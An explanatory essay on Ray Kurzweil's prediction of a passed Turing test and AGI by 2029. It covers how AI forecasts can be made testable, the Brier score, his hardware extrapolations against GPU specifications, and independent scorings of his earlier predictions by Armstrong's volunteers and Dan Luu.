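# Kurzweil's 2029 prediction and the record of expert forecasts about AI milestones

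## What a prediction about AI must say before it can be checked

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has predicted since 1999 that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human. He recalled the 1999 date in a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). He also expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029. Kurzweil defined AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can in a June 2024 email to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who expects no AGI by 2029 and published the email (Marcus 2024).

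While 2029 was far away, nobody had to settle what would count as fulfilling Kurzweil's prediction. As of October 2026, it is a little over two years away, and other people's forecasts have moved closer to it. Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Fortune (2026) revisited Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* after recent remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, revived interest in its subject.

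Confident dates for AI have a long history. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Many of those dates have passed, so they offer some evidence, before 2029, of how far to trust a date like Kurzweil's. Checking them requires first working out what each forecaster claimed, which is often harder than finding out what happened.

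### The five parts

Armstrong and Sotala count anything that constrains our expectations of the future as a prediction. This includes conditional claims (cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment), plans (scanning a brain and simulating the scan would produce an AI) and general statements about the field. Most of the famous cases are of a simpler kind, the milestone prediction, in which someone says that a machine will do a specific thing by a specific date. To score one, a reader needs to know the event, the date, how likely the forecaster thinks the event is by then, what conditions apply, and who will judge.

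Suppose that somebody announced in 1980: "Computers will understand language by 1990."

The event is the weakest part of the prediction. A program that obeys a typed request to print the March accounts understands language in some sense, and such programs already existed in 1980. A critic could equally insist on a machine that understands jokes. Naming an observable event would fix this. For example, a program reads a newspaper article that is new to it and answers twenty written questions, getting at least as many right as the median of a hundred adult readers. Armstrong and Sotala apply the same standard to real predictions. They saw no need to clarify Kurzweil's statement that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. But for another author's forecast of an AI "Omega point" in 2040, they write that one has to read the source carefully to learn what counts as an Omega point.

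"By 1990" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, so the repaired version gives 31 December 1990. A less obvious ambiguity is what kind of date the forecaster means. Some forecasters name the year by which they would be astonished not to have seen the event, and others name their median, the year they think the event is as likely to come before as after. Armstrong and Sotala assigned a "median AI" date, the second kind, to each of the 95 dated predictions they compared. Kurzweil seems to mean the first kind. He told Science Friday that the Turing test would probably be passed before 2029. At a conference in San Francisco in April 2026, he allowed that the definition of AGI may be vague but said that AGI would certainly come by 2029 at the latest, as 이 (2026) reported in Korean in *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*. By that wording, arrival in 2031 would clearly be a miss.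 Giving a probability removes the ambiguity, and the invented forecaster, when pressed, says 70%.

A prediction must also state its conditions. Anyone forecasting in 1980 probably assumed that governments would keep funding research and that somebody would choose to build the program. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, want forecasters to state such assumptions because the real disagreement is often about them. One of their examples is Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which is a robust trend but arguably needs a free market. Stating an assumption makes a prediction weaker, since it no longer covers futures in which the assumption fails. Kurzweil's date depends on the price of computation continuing to fall as it has on his chart, yet he states the date unconditionally. The invented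 forecast needs only one condition, which is that at least three research groups enter a program. If fewer do, the forecast is void.

Finally, a prediction should say who will judge it, and the judge should not be the forecaster. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86% in 2010, while some independent estimates were much lower. He is also writing a book called *AGI Is Here!*, which the magazine Worth lists for January 2029, so he will have a public stake in the verdict early in the deadline year. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, calls for keeping test items private and having an independent third party audit both the tasks and the results. Both safeguards also suit the invented case.

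With all five parts in place, the forecast reads:

> There is a 70% chance that, on or before 31 December 1990, a computer program will read a newspaper article it has not seen before and answer twenty written questions about it at least as well as the median of a hundred adult readers. Three language teachers with no stake in the result will write the questions after the programs have been submitted, and will mark the answers without knowing which came from people. If fewer than three research groups enter, the forecast is void.

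A rule of this kind, fixed in advance, is a resolution criterion. The repaired forecast is also a narrower claim than the original. Someone who predicted that AI would "understand language" may have meant much more than reading comprehension, and could fairly object to being judged by a reading test. Armstrong and Sotala warn people against stretching claims they dislike or trimming claims they favour. They recommend looking for the most reasonable testable version of a claim, though people can still disagree about which version is reasonable.

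### Two events with loose edges: the Turing test and AGI

Armstrong and Sotala judged Kurzweil's sentence a little generously. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test, which he called "the Imitation Game", in 1950 instead of defining intelligence. In *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, Kahn (2026) describes the test's basic form. A machine and a person converse by text, and a human judge reads the exchange and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably do so.

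The prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 doesn't specify how long the conversation lasts, how expert the judge is, how many judges there are or how many of them the machine must fool. These details decide the result, but Kurzweil remarked on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* that Turing's paper has only a few lines about the test. Eliza, an MIT chatbot of the mid-1960s, imitated a psychotherapist. It had a weak grasp of language and relied on replies such as "Tell me more", yet some users believed that it understood them. Another chatbot, Eugene Goostman, officially passed a live Turing test competition in 2014, though Kahn points out that it lacked most human cognitive skills. If any pass counts, Kurzweil's prediction came true fifteen years early. He plainly means a harder test, and his bet on 2029 has written rules that specify how much harder.

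AGI has a different problem, which is that the term can refer to several different events. Mark Gubrud coined it in 1997 for systems that would rival the human brain and could be used in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the term again a few years later, and has since described AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive things people typically can. Kahn asks which things and which people this definition means.

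Recent attempts at a measurable definition of AGI set different standards. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), from a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, takes a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts human psychometric tests to ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% on that scale, and GPT-5, the strongest model the team tested, scored 57%. Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, but compare the machine with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They describe two levels, beating the median person on all ten faculties and reaching the 99th percentile on all ten, which could be years of progress apart. Kahn reads the median as their minimum for AGI.

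Other definitions are economic rather than psychological. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". According to press reports that Kahn cites, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had already arrived, in answer to an interviewer who had defined it as an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Hassabis instead uses the term to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for them by training a system on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity.

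Kurzweil's definition is one of the cognitive ones. It covers "any" cognitive task, so a single task that AI could not do would defeat the claim. What "an educated human" can do could mean what a typical graduate can do, or everything that some educated person somewhere can do, including every specialism. His email to Marcus suggests the first, because it says that matching the best human poets is a higher bar than AGI and might take longer. People who agree on "AGI by 2029" may therefore be forecasting different things, a reservation Free Press Journal makes about the apparent agreement among the heads of AI companies.

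### Ability and use

Some predictions concern what a machine can do in a test, and others concern how widely people use it. *Machines of Loving Grace* credits Kurzweil with one of each: that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and that airborne drones would be commonplace in military conflicts by 2009. A single match can settle the chess prediction once someone specifies which human the computer must beat. Checking the drone prediction requires a survey of armies and a definition of "commonplace".

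AI systems can usually do a task before people use them for it, and the delay can be long because cost, law and caution all slow adoption. Kurzweil told Science Friday that computers will drive much more safely than people, and that self-driving cars have been slow to arrive partly because of the wish to avoid any accidents. Burnell and colleagues distinguish ability from use because a good score on cognitive tests does not show that a system will work in a particular job, so anyone deploying it has to evaluate it on that job as well.

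Kurzweil's 2029 prediction is about ability. By his definition, it would be correct if AGI existed in a single laboratory, even if office work hadn't changed. The $100 billion clause depends instead on customers and prices, so a company could conceivably meet it with a system that fails many tasks an educated person finds easy.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Once forecasts carry probabilities, a reader can grade a forecaster's confidence as well as the outcomes. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the things to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% come true. The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is a common measure of accuracy that rewards calibration. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not)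 and square the difference. Then average over all *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who says 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36. Saying 90% rather than 60% therefore improves the score by 0.15 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.45 if it doesn't, so it improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 75%. If the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

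Judging calibration requires many forecasts. Someone who makes ten predictions at 90% and sees nine come true has an average Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. A calibrated forecaster should miss about one in ten at that level. If only six come true, the average is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by saying 50% every time, with no knowledge of the subject.

Most of the famous AI predictions gave no probability, so we can judge whether they were right but not whether they were well calibrated. Armstrong and Sotala summarise Turing's prediction as a 30% pass rate on his test by 2000, but that figure describes how well the machine would do, and their summary gives no number for how sure Turing was. The mathematician I. J. Good came closer to giving a probability in 1965, when he called it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent"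 machine within the twentieth century. If he meant 55%, his miss gets a Brier score of 0.30, where lower is better. The same miss from someone who was 99% sure would get 0.98. An anonymous website, The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), lists Good's forecast as falsified, just as it does forecasts with no hedge.

Kurzweil's "certainly" sounds like 95% or more, but that number is the listener's guess. When he said "probably" in 2024, he was talking about an earlier arrival, for which he gave no date. Even if he had stated a probability for 2029, it would produce only one Brier score once the year is over, and one score is not enough to tell whether he or Marcus is well calibrated.

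### Late, different or absent

Some predictions that miss their dates come true later, while others remain unfulfilled. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions labels predictions only "falsified" or "open", and it lists as falsified both the 1958 forecast of a computer chess champion within ten years and Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The chess forecast was fulfilled in 1997, so the forecaster was wrong about speed, and someone who learned from that mistake would predict later dates. It is hard to learn even that much from Good's forecast so far, because his machine had not been built when the century ended and nobody yet knows how long the delay will be.

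A predicted event sometimes happens in a form that the forecaster would hardly have recognised. In 2014, fourteen years after the date Turing had predicted, the chatbot Eugene Goostman passed what people called a Turing test, but it had little of the intelligence that the test was supposed to detect. A more accurate date would not have fixed the prediction, because the problem was the choice of event.

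Whether a predicted milestone counts as late or absent also depends on when we check. In 1980 the chess forecast was twelve years overdue, and no one could have known that it would come true seventeen years later. If 2029 ends without AGI, it may likewise take a long time to find out whether Kurzweil was off by three years or by thirty.

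## What Kurzweil predicted for 2029 and how he reached the date

Kurzweil first predicted in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that a computer would pass the Turing test "sometime between 2020 and 2070", and would do well enough that "no reasonable person familiar with the field" would dispute the result. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he replaced the range with 2029. He wrote that machines would by then pass "routinely", though people would still argue about how machine intelligence compared with human intelligence.

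In 2002 he accepted a bet from Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The two men wrote rules that Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), calls "much more difficult than other interpretations". He repeated the Turing date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but he was also making broader claims. Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, published a timeline of his in which machine intelligence matches human intelligence "in range and subtlety" in 2030. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he has repeatedly claimed that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", which, taken literally, includes physical work such as surgery and plumbing.

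By 2024 the two kinds of claim had merged. In the new book, Kurzweil describes his prediction as a passed Turing test and says it has been consistent since 1999, while his publisher says on the cover that he predicted "human-level intelligence by 2029". Kurzweil predicted AGI in his email to Marcus that June and again in his San Francisco talk of April 2026. 차's Korean newspaper report on the talk, *커즈와일 “2032년 이후 노화 사망 사라질 것”*, describes AGI as AI that teaches itself and solves complex problems in several fields, which is a lower bar than the "any cognitive task" in Kurzweil's email.

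Kurzweil has kept the same year since 1999, but the event he predicts has grown from a typed conversation to general competence. He sees no change, because he thinks a machine able to pass a properly demanding test would already be far beyond the best people in most fields. In his view, it would have to hide this ability, since instant answers to hard mathematics would reveal that it was a machine. He may be right about the hardest versions of the test. But a machine could conceivably keep up a long conversation as well as a person and still be unable to carry out a year of research, in which case the 1999 prediction would be true and the 2026 one false.

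### The law of accelerating returns

The date rests on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, his thesis that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance speeds up the next. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how much speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would make a straight line. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he observed that it took ninety years to build the first $1,000 computer that could execute a million instructions per second, and that the speed $1,000 bought was now rising by another million instructions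 per second every day.

Moore's law, which describes the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last part of this curve. Kurzweil found the same trend in the electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors that came before integrated circuits.

He also offered a small mathematical model of why this should happen, which he set out most fully in an appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let *V* be computing speed per unit of cost and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Better knowledge makes faster computers, and faster computers add to knowledge:

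*V* = *c*₁*W*  and  d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Substituting one into the other gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, so knowledge grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil adds the resources that people devote to computing, *N*, and assumes that they also grow exponentially. The second equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*, and its solution is a double exponential, in which the rate of growth increases over time.

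The model has no term for ideas becoming harder to find. It assumes that a given amount of computing adds as much knowledge in 2020 as it did in 1920. Its result also depends heavily on which feedback one assumes. Kurzweil shows in the same appendix that if knowledge grew at a rate proportional to its own square, it would become infinite on a particular date. He rejects this, partly because matter and energy seem finite and partly because a double exponential fits the data. So he chose the shape of the curve by looking at the 49 machines, and the equations give a possible reason for it.

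### From the brain to a date

To turn the curve into a date for machine intelligence, Kurzweil needed a figure for the brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by an average of 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

This is the 1999 estimate of 20 million billion. *'Human' machines*, a Christian Science Monitor review from that year, gives the figure as "about 20 billion", which is a million times too low.

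In 2005 he halved the estimate to 10¹⁶, which he said was enough for a functional simulation, one that reproduces what each region of the brain does. He estimated that simulating the important behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹. His inputs have changed little since. In the 2024 book he still puts the speed of neural processing at several hundred cycles per second.

The next step is to find where the computing curve reaches the brain figure. The formula that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines gives *S*, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in a given year:

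*S* = 10^(6.00 × 3.40^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

For 2023, 3.40 to the power 1.23 is about 4.505. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 16.03, so $1,000 should buy just over 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By then that number doubles in about eleven months, so it reaches Kurzweil's older estimate for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶, before the end of the same year. He could therefore halve his estimate and keep "around the year 2023" as the crossing date in both works. In his prose, however, he also wrote that personal computers would match the brain by around 2020.

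Kurzweil considered this insensitivity a strength. When a sceptic suggested at a public discussion in 2000 that the brain might be far more complex than he supposed, he answered that an error of a factor of a thousand would delay his date by nine years, and an error of a factor of a million by seventeen. These figures depend on the assumed doubling times. If computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months, an error of a factor of a thousand means a delay of more than thirteen years.

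Kurzweil had no formula for the last step, from a fast enough computer to an intelligent one. In the 2005 book he expected brain scanning to produce an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. That is six to nine years after the hardware crossing, depending on which crossing date one uses. The interval is a judgement about neuroscience, and it does not fit well with his own account of brain scanning. In 2001 he called scanning from inside, with billions of blood-cell-sized robots in the brain's capillaries, the most practical way to capture all the relevant detail. He expected such robots to be viable by 2030, a year after his date for the Turing test.

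AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument in Kurzweil's 2005 book. It attributes the book's 2045 date for the Singularity largely to hardware extrapolation combined with a guess about how much computing would disrupt society. It treats 2029, the date for a machine passing the Turing test, as a related claim and gives no separate derivation for it. That seems fair, because the hardware argument explains why Kurzweil expected the 2020s to matter but gives no reason to choose 2029 over 2026 or 2035.

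### What $1,000 buys

The hardware forecast, at least, can be checked directly. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card released in 2018 at prices from $999, cost about $1,000 in 2019. Nvidia launched the RTX 5080 in January 2025 at a list price of $999. Cards like these can do arithmetic at several levels of precision. A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, while a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, but a chip can multiply many more 4-bit numbers in the same time. The speeds below are the peak rates in Nvidia's specifications, which real programs rarely reach.

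| Card | Precision | Operations per second | Share of 2 × 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 32-bit | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 1/1,500 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 16-bit | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1/190 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 4-bit | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1/46 |
| RTX 5080 | 32-bit | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 1/360 |
| RTX 5080 | 16-bit | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1/89 |
| RTX 5080 | 4-bit | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1/22 |

Every row shows a shortfall for 2019, though its size varies more than thirtyfold with the choice of precision. The 4-bit rows are arguably the fair ones, because Kurzweil assumed in 2001 that machines imitating the brain would use simple neural-network calculations, at least a hundred times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. Adjusting for inflation also helps his prediction, since $1,000 in 1999 is nearly $2,000 now, the list price of the larger RTX 5090. Nvidia advertises 3.4 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second for that card, including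 multiplications by zero that the chip skips, but this is still only a sixth of Kurzweil's 1999 estimate for the brain.

A smaller estimate of the brain's computing speed gives a different answer, and a well-known one predates Kurzweil's. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had used the same method in *Mind Children* (1988), but he compared the retina's work with that of computer-vision programs and scaled up to the whole brain, rather than counting connections. This gave about 10¹³ calculations per second, and he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In a 1998 essay, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, he raised the figure to 10¹⁴ and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s.

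Moravec's hardware dates have held up well. The RTX 2080 Ti exceeded his 1988 figure more than a decade ahead of his date, even in 32-bit arithmetic. In 2019, the same card met his 1998 figure in 16-bit arithmetic but fell short of it by a factor of seven in 32-bit.

Yet in 1988 Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by about 2038. That is about nine years later than Kurzweil's date, even though Moravec's estimate of the computing needed to match the brain was 2,000 times lower. Robots also have to see and move, which explains some of the difference. But although the two men shared a method, the order of their dates evidently doesn't follow from their estimates of the brain. The dates depend mostly on their assumptions about software.

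### The objections, and his replies

Critics of the 2005 book often pointed out that exponential growth stops, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run out of food. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, argued that real growth follows an S-shaped curve. He said that after the point Kurzweil calls the "knee", where growth seems about to explode, there would be only another factor of 100 to come.

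Kurzweil agrees about individual technologies. He wrote in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that each way of building computers follows its own S-curve. But he argues that a new technology takes over as progress in the old one levels off, which by his count had already happened at least four times. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computing per dollar had improved a billionfold since his student days and would do so again in the next 25 years.

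Growth has continued, although the successor he called "obvious", circuits built in three dimensions, has not replaced the flat silicon chip as he described. Much of the gain for AI came from chips that do many calculations at once, at lower numerical precision. By Kurzweil's own 2024 figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That is well above Modis's factor of 100, if one places the knee in 2005.

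Kurzweil's fitted curve rises by a factor of about 220,000 between 2005 and 2023, roughly twenty times the growth he reports. He now gives the doubling time as about sixteen months, whereas in 2001 he gave it as one year and said it was shrinking. The billionfold gain over 25 years that he predicted in 2009 would require a doubling every ten months, while doubling every sixteen months would produce a gain of about 440,000-fold. Computing per dollar has kept growing exponentially, but without the acceleration that gives the law its name. If it keeps doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second in about 2031, and the same number of 32-bit operations in about 2036.

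Even those dates may be too early, because the trend depends on which machines one plots. Between the two cards in the table, speed at 32 bits grew about fourfold in a little over six years, or a doubling roughly every three years. Kurzweil's 2024 chart plots the "best achieved" price-performance, so it follows the record holders, while his 2001 chart used 49 "famous" machines. Neither choice is unreasonable, but someone who selects the points after the fact, and decides whether an addition on a mechanical calculator counts the same as a step in a neural network, can easily produce a smooth curve. Kurzweil's best defence is that he found similar growth in memory, DNA sequencing and internet hosts. He also argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* that even the Great Depression was a weak cycle on top of the trend. This makes it hard to believe that the exponential growth is only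 a result of how he picked his points. The extra upward bend is less robust, and it did not hold up in new data.

Kurzweil largely concedes the objection that hardware does not supply software. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that many observers accepted his hardware forecast but that the software was "more controversial". In the 2001 essay, he calls brain-level computing power necessary but not sufficient. Events have confirmed that it is not sufficient. China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer passed 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2013, but nobody knew how to make it think. Kurzweil argued that engineers would copy the software from the brain, since scanners were improving exponentially too. The neuroscientist David Linden replied that Kurzweil was mistaking data collection for insight, and that understanding of the brain grows linearly even if scans accumulate exponentially.

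### Large language models

AI did not need to wait for neuroscience. If it had, Linden's objection would have been very damaging. Large language models, which made 2029 look plausible to many more people, learn to predict text from enormous amounts of writing. Their artificial neurons are loosely based on biology, an idea from the middle of the last century, but their builders did not work from a scan of a brain. The approach Kurzweil called "the most compelling scenario" for obtaining the software of intelligence contributed very little to these models.

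In the same 2001 essay, Kurzweil also mentioned another route. He expected computers to read on their own by the second decade of the century, and then to work through all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals, modelling what they read. That is impressively close to how AI acquired its knowledge. It doesn't repair his derivation of the date, however, because he attached no calculation to it and the years he allowed for software were for studying the brain.

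The stronger argument for his method is the looser claim that the price of computing holds back AI and that AI will improve as the price falls. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil recalls visiting Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of an early neural network called the Perceptron, in 1964. Rosenblatt told him that the network's failures came from having too few layers. Networks with many layers needed far more computing and data than anyone could then afford, and they came to dominate the field only in the 2010s. Kurzweil estimates that the price of computing fell by a factor of about 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016. Researchers also had to find designs and training methods that could use the cheaper computing, but it is hard to imagine these networks succeeding at 1969 prices.

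None of this gives a special role to the date when $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain. Companies train their leading models in data centres that cost vastly more than that, and how much computing they can afford depends on investors as well as chip prices. Kurzweil's model includes rising spending only as something that makes chips improve faster. He didn't use it to work out when somebody would pay for a machine with the power of a thousand brains.

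Language models therefore support his general bet on cheap computation, but not the calculation that led him to 2029. The date could still prove right. Hardware costing $1,000 has fallen behind his projected curve, but useful software arrived without the brain science he thought it would need. If AGI arrives by 2029, these two large errors will have partly cancelled out. Kurzweil would deserve credit for the date, especially as he held to it for decades when most of his field thought it absurdly early. But his success would be a poor reason to trust his date for the Singularity, which depends on the same curve for another sixteen years.

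## Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019, scored by himself and by others

People who trust the 2029 date because of Kurzweil's record usually cite his own figure that 86% of his predictions have come true. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) marked the 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He called 115 of them entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Counting the essentially correct ones as successes gives 127 out of 147, or 86%. An earlier count of his gave 102 out of 108, or 94%.

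The 86% score covers only Kurzweil's 147 predictions for 2009, which he made roughly a decade ahead and marked himself. None of them said that a machine would match human intelligence by 2009, so the score doesn't measure his accuracy on AGI. The same book also contains predictions for 2019, 2029 and 2099, which nobody could have marked in 2010. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, has nevertheless described the 147 as the predictions Kurzweil has made since the 1990s, which makes the score sound like a career total.

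Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it had missed 2009 but would probably come true within a year or two. He thought this was fair because the book dated its predictions by decade. One critic had mocked his prediction that a top supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second) by 2009. Kurzweil replied that IBM was already building one that would start operating in 2012. Without credit for the essentially correct predictions, his score falls only from 86% to 78%, so this allowance explains little of the gap between the score he gave himself and the scores others gave him.

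Most of the gap comes from how he interpreted his own predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct partly because people wore iPods on their sleeves and a company sold a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, though a gadget in a pocket is only loosely "embedded". He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. To get close to a dozen, he counted the printer on the desk, and he expected the extra cores in new processors to make up the difference. He insisted that three-dimensional chips were in common use, though he also cited a forecast that chips stacked by one leading method would make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

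Other scores are hard to dispute. Kurzweil had predicted that individuals would mainly use portable computers, and laptops outsold desktops worldwide for the first time in the third quarter of 2008. He was also right about the direction of the market for music, films and books, which was moving from discs and paper to downloads.

Kurzweil complained that his critics picked out the misses. One of them, he wrote, had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored nearly all the rest. His complaint is reasonable, since anybody can make a forecaster look bad by choosing the examples. Scoring every prediction, or a random sample, avoids this. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* treats the difficulty of scoring his record as part of the problem.

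### Volunteers mark the predictions for 2009

Stuart Armstrong, who had also worked on the database of 257 AI predictions, first assessed a random sample of ten of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) reports that he judged five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. He didn't want to rely on a single assessor, so he asked for volunteers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and on Reddit's futurology forum. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine of them assessed predictions.

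Armstrong published the instructions in a companion post, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*. He split Kurzweil's text into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the list in a different random order. The volunteers rated each statement as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many of the predictions into a ten-year format.

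He was stricter about wording. The volunteers could not give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt. They had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have taken it to mean, and whether someone who believed it then could have profited from it. But they could not mark a prediction down for being obvious, so "computers will get faster" would have counted as true.

The nine volunteers returned 531 marks, about three for each of the 172 statements. Of these marks, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. One person marked every statement and so supplied nearly a third of the total, but giving each volunteer equal weight made little difference. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, could choose which statements to mark. This group was harsher, with 30% of its marks true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

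Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". Armstrong considered even 30% far better than chance, because these were not yes-or-no questions and a random guess about the future would nearly always be wrong. But an informed person in 1999 would also have done much better than random guessing, and nobody had asked a comparison group to write down predictions at the time, so it is hard to know what "acceptable" should mean here.

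The volunteers probably had biases, though it isn't obvious in which direction. People who read LessWrong are unusually interested in advanced AI, which might make them sympathetic to Kurzweil or anxious not to seem gullible. They also knew whose predictions they were marking. In the discussion under the results, one reader pointed out that people tend not to know about the newest products, and may therefore mark true predictions as false. Some of the evidence in Kurzweil's essay was obscure, such as the Japanese glasses that project images onto the retina.

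The totals also depend on how the marker divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be conventional. One participant marked the intelligent roads false and the conventional local roads true, which gave Kurzweil one success out of two even though nobody built the road system he described.

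### Dan Luu's stricter rule

In 2022 Dan Luu, a software engineer, reviewed several well-known futurists and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. He used the version of Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions that Diamandis had cited to support the 86% figure. Most of the predictions were for 2009 or 2019. Luu left out those he found too vague or couldn't check, and judged 4 of the remaining 59 correct. Including some borderline cases that he excluded raises the score to 7 out of 62, or 11%.

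Luu took each sentence literally and required every part of it to be true. He marked as false the prediction that people in 2009 would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, because only the book-sized ones had arrived. He also discounted many of the successes as safe bets, such as the prediction that the world economy would not collapse before 2019.

Luu's scoring has its own weaknesses. He worked alone and scored an encyclopedia's summary rather than the book. The summary omits some of Kurzweil's hits, including the defeat of the world chess champion, and some bad misses, such as a life expectancy of over a hundred by 2019. But unlike the volunteer exercise, Luu's compared Kurzweil with other forecasters. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, so Kurzweil's 7% is fairly normal among the futurists he scored. Steve Yegge,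 a programmer who made nine predictions about his own industry in 2004, scored 50%. However, Luu had chosen Yegge because he remembered him as accurate, and most of Yegge's predictions were for only five to ten years ahead.

Three of the predictions for 2009 show why the totals differ so much:

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's mark | Volunteers' rule | Luu's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cables are disappearing | Correct | Weakly true | False |
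| People create most text by dictating to software | Partly correct | False | False |
| People use displays built into eyeglasses | Correct | Weakly false | False |

Kurzweil defended his prediction about cables by pointing out that wireless devices were spreading and that he had said cables were disappearing, not already gone. Armstrong rated the prediction weakly true, although his own office was full of cables. Luu marked it false because cables were still nowhere near disappearing in 2022.

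The dictation prediction was clearly wrong, since most people were still typing in 2009. Kurzweil gave himself partial credit because a dictation program had become one of the most popular free iPhone apps that December. Armstrong marked it false because he had never seen anyone dictate a document of any length and the software still made more errors than human transcribers. It also counts as wrong under Luu's rule, which allows no partial credit.

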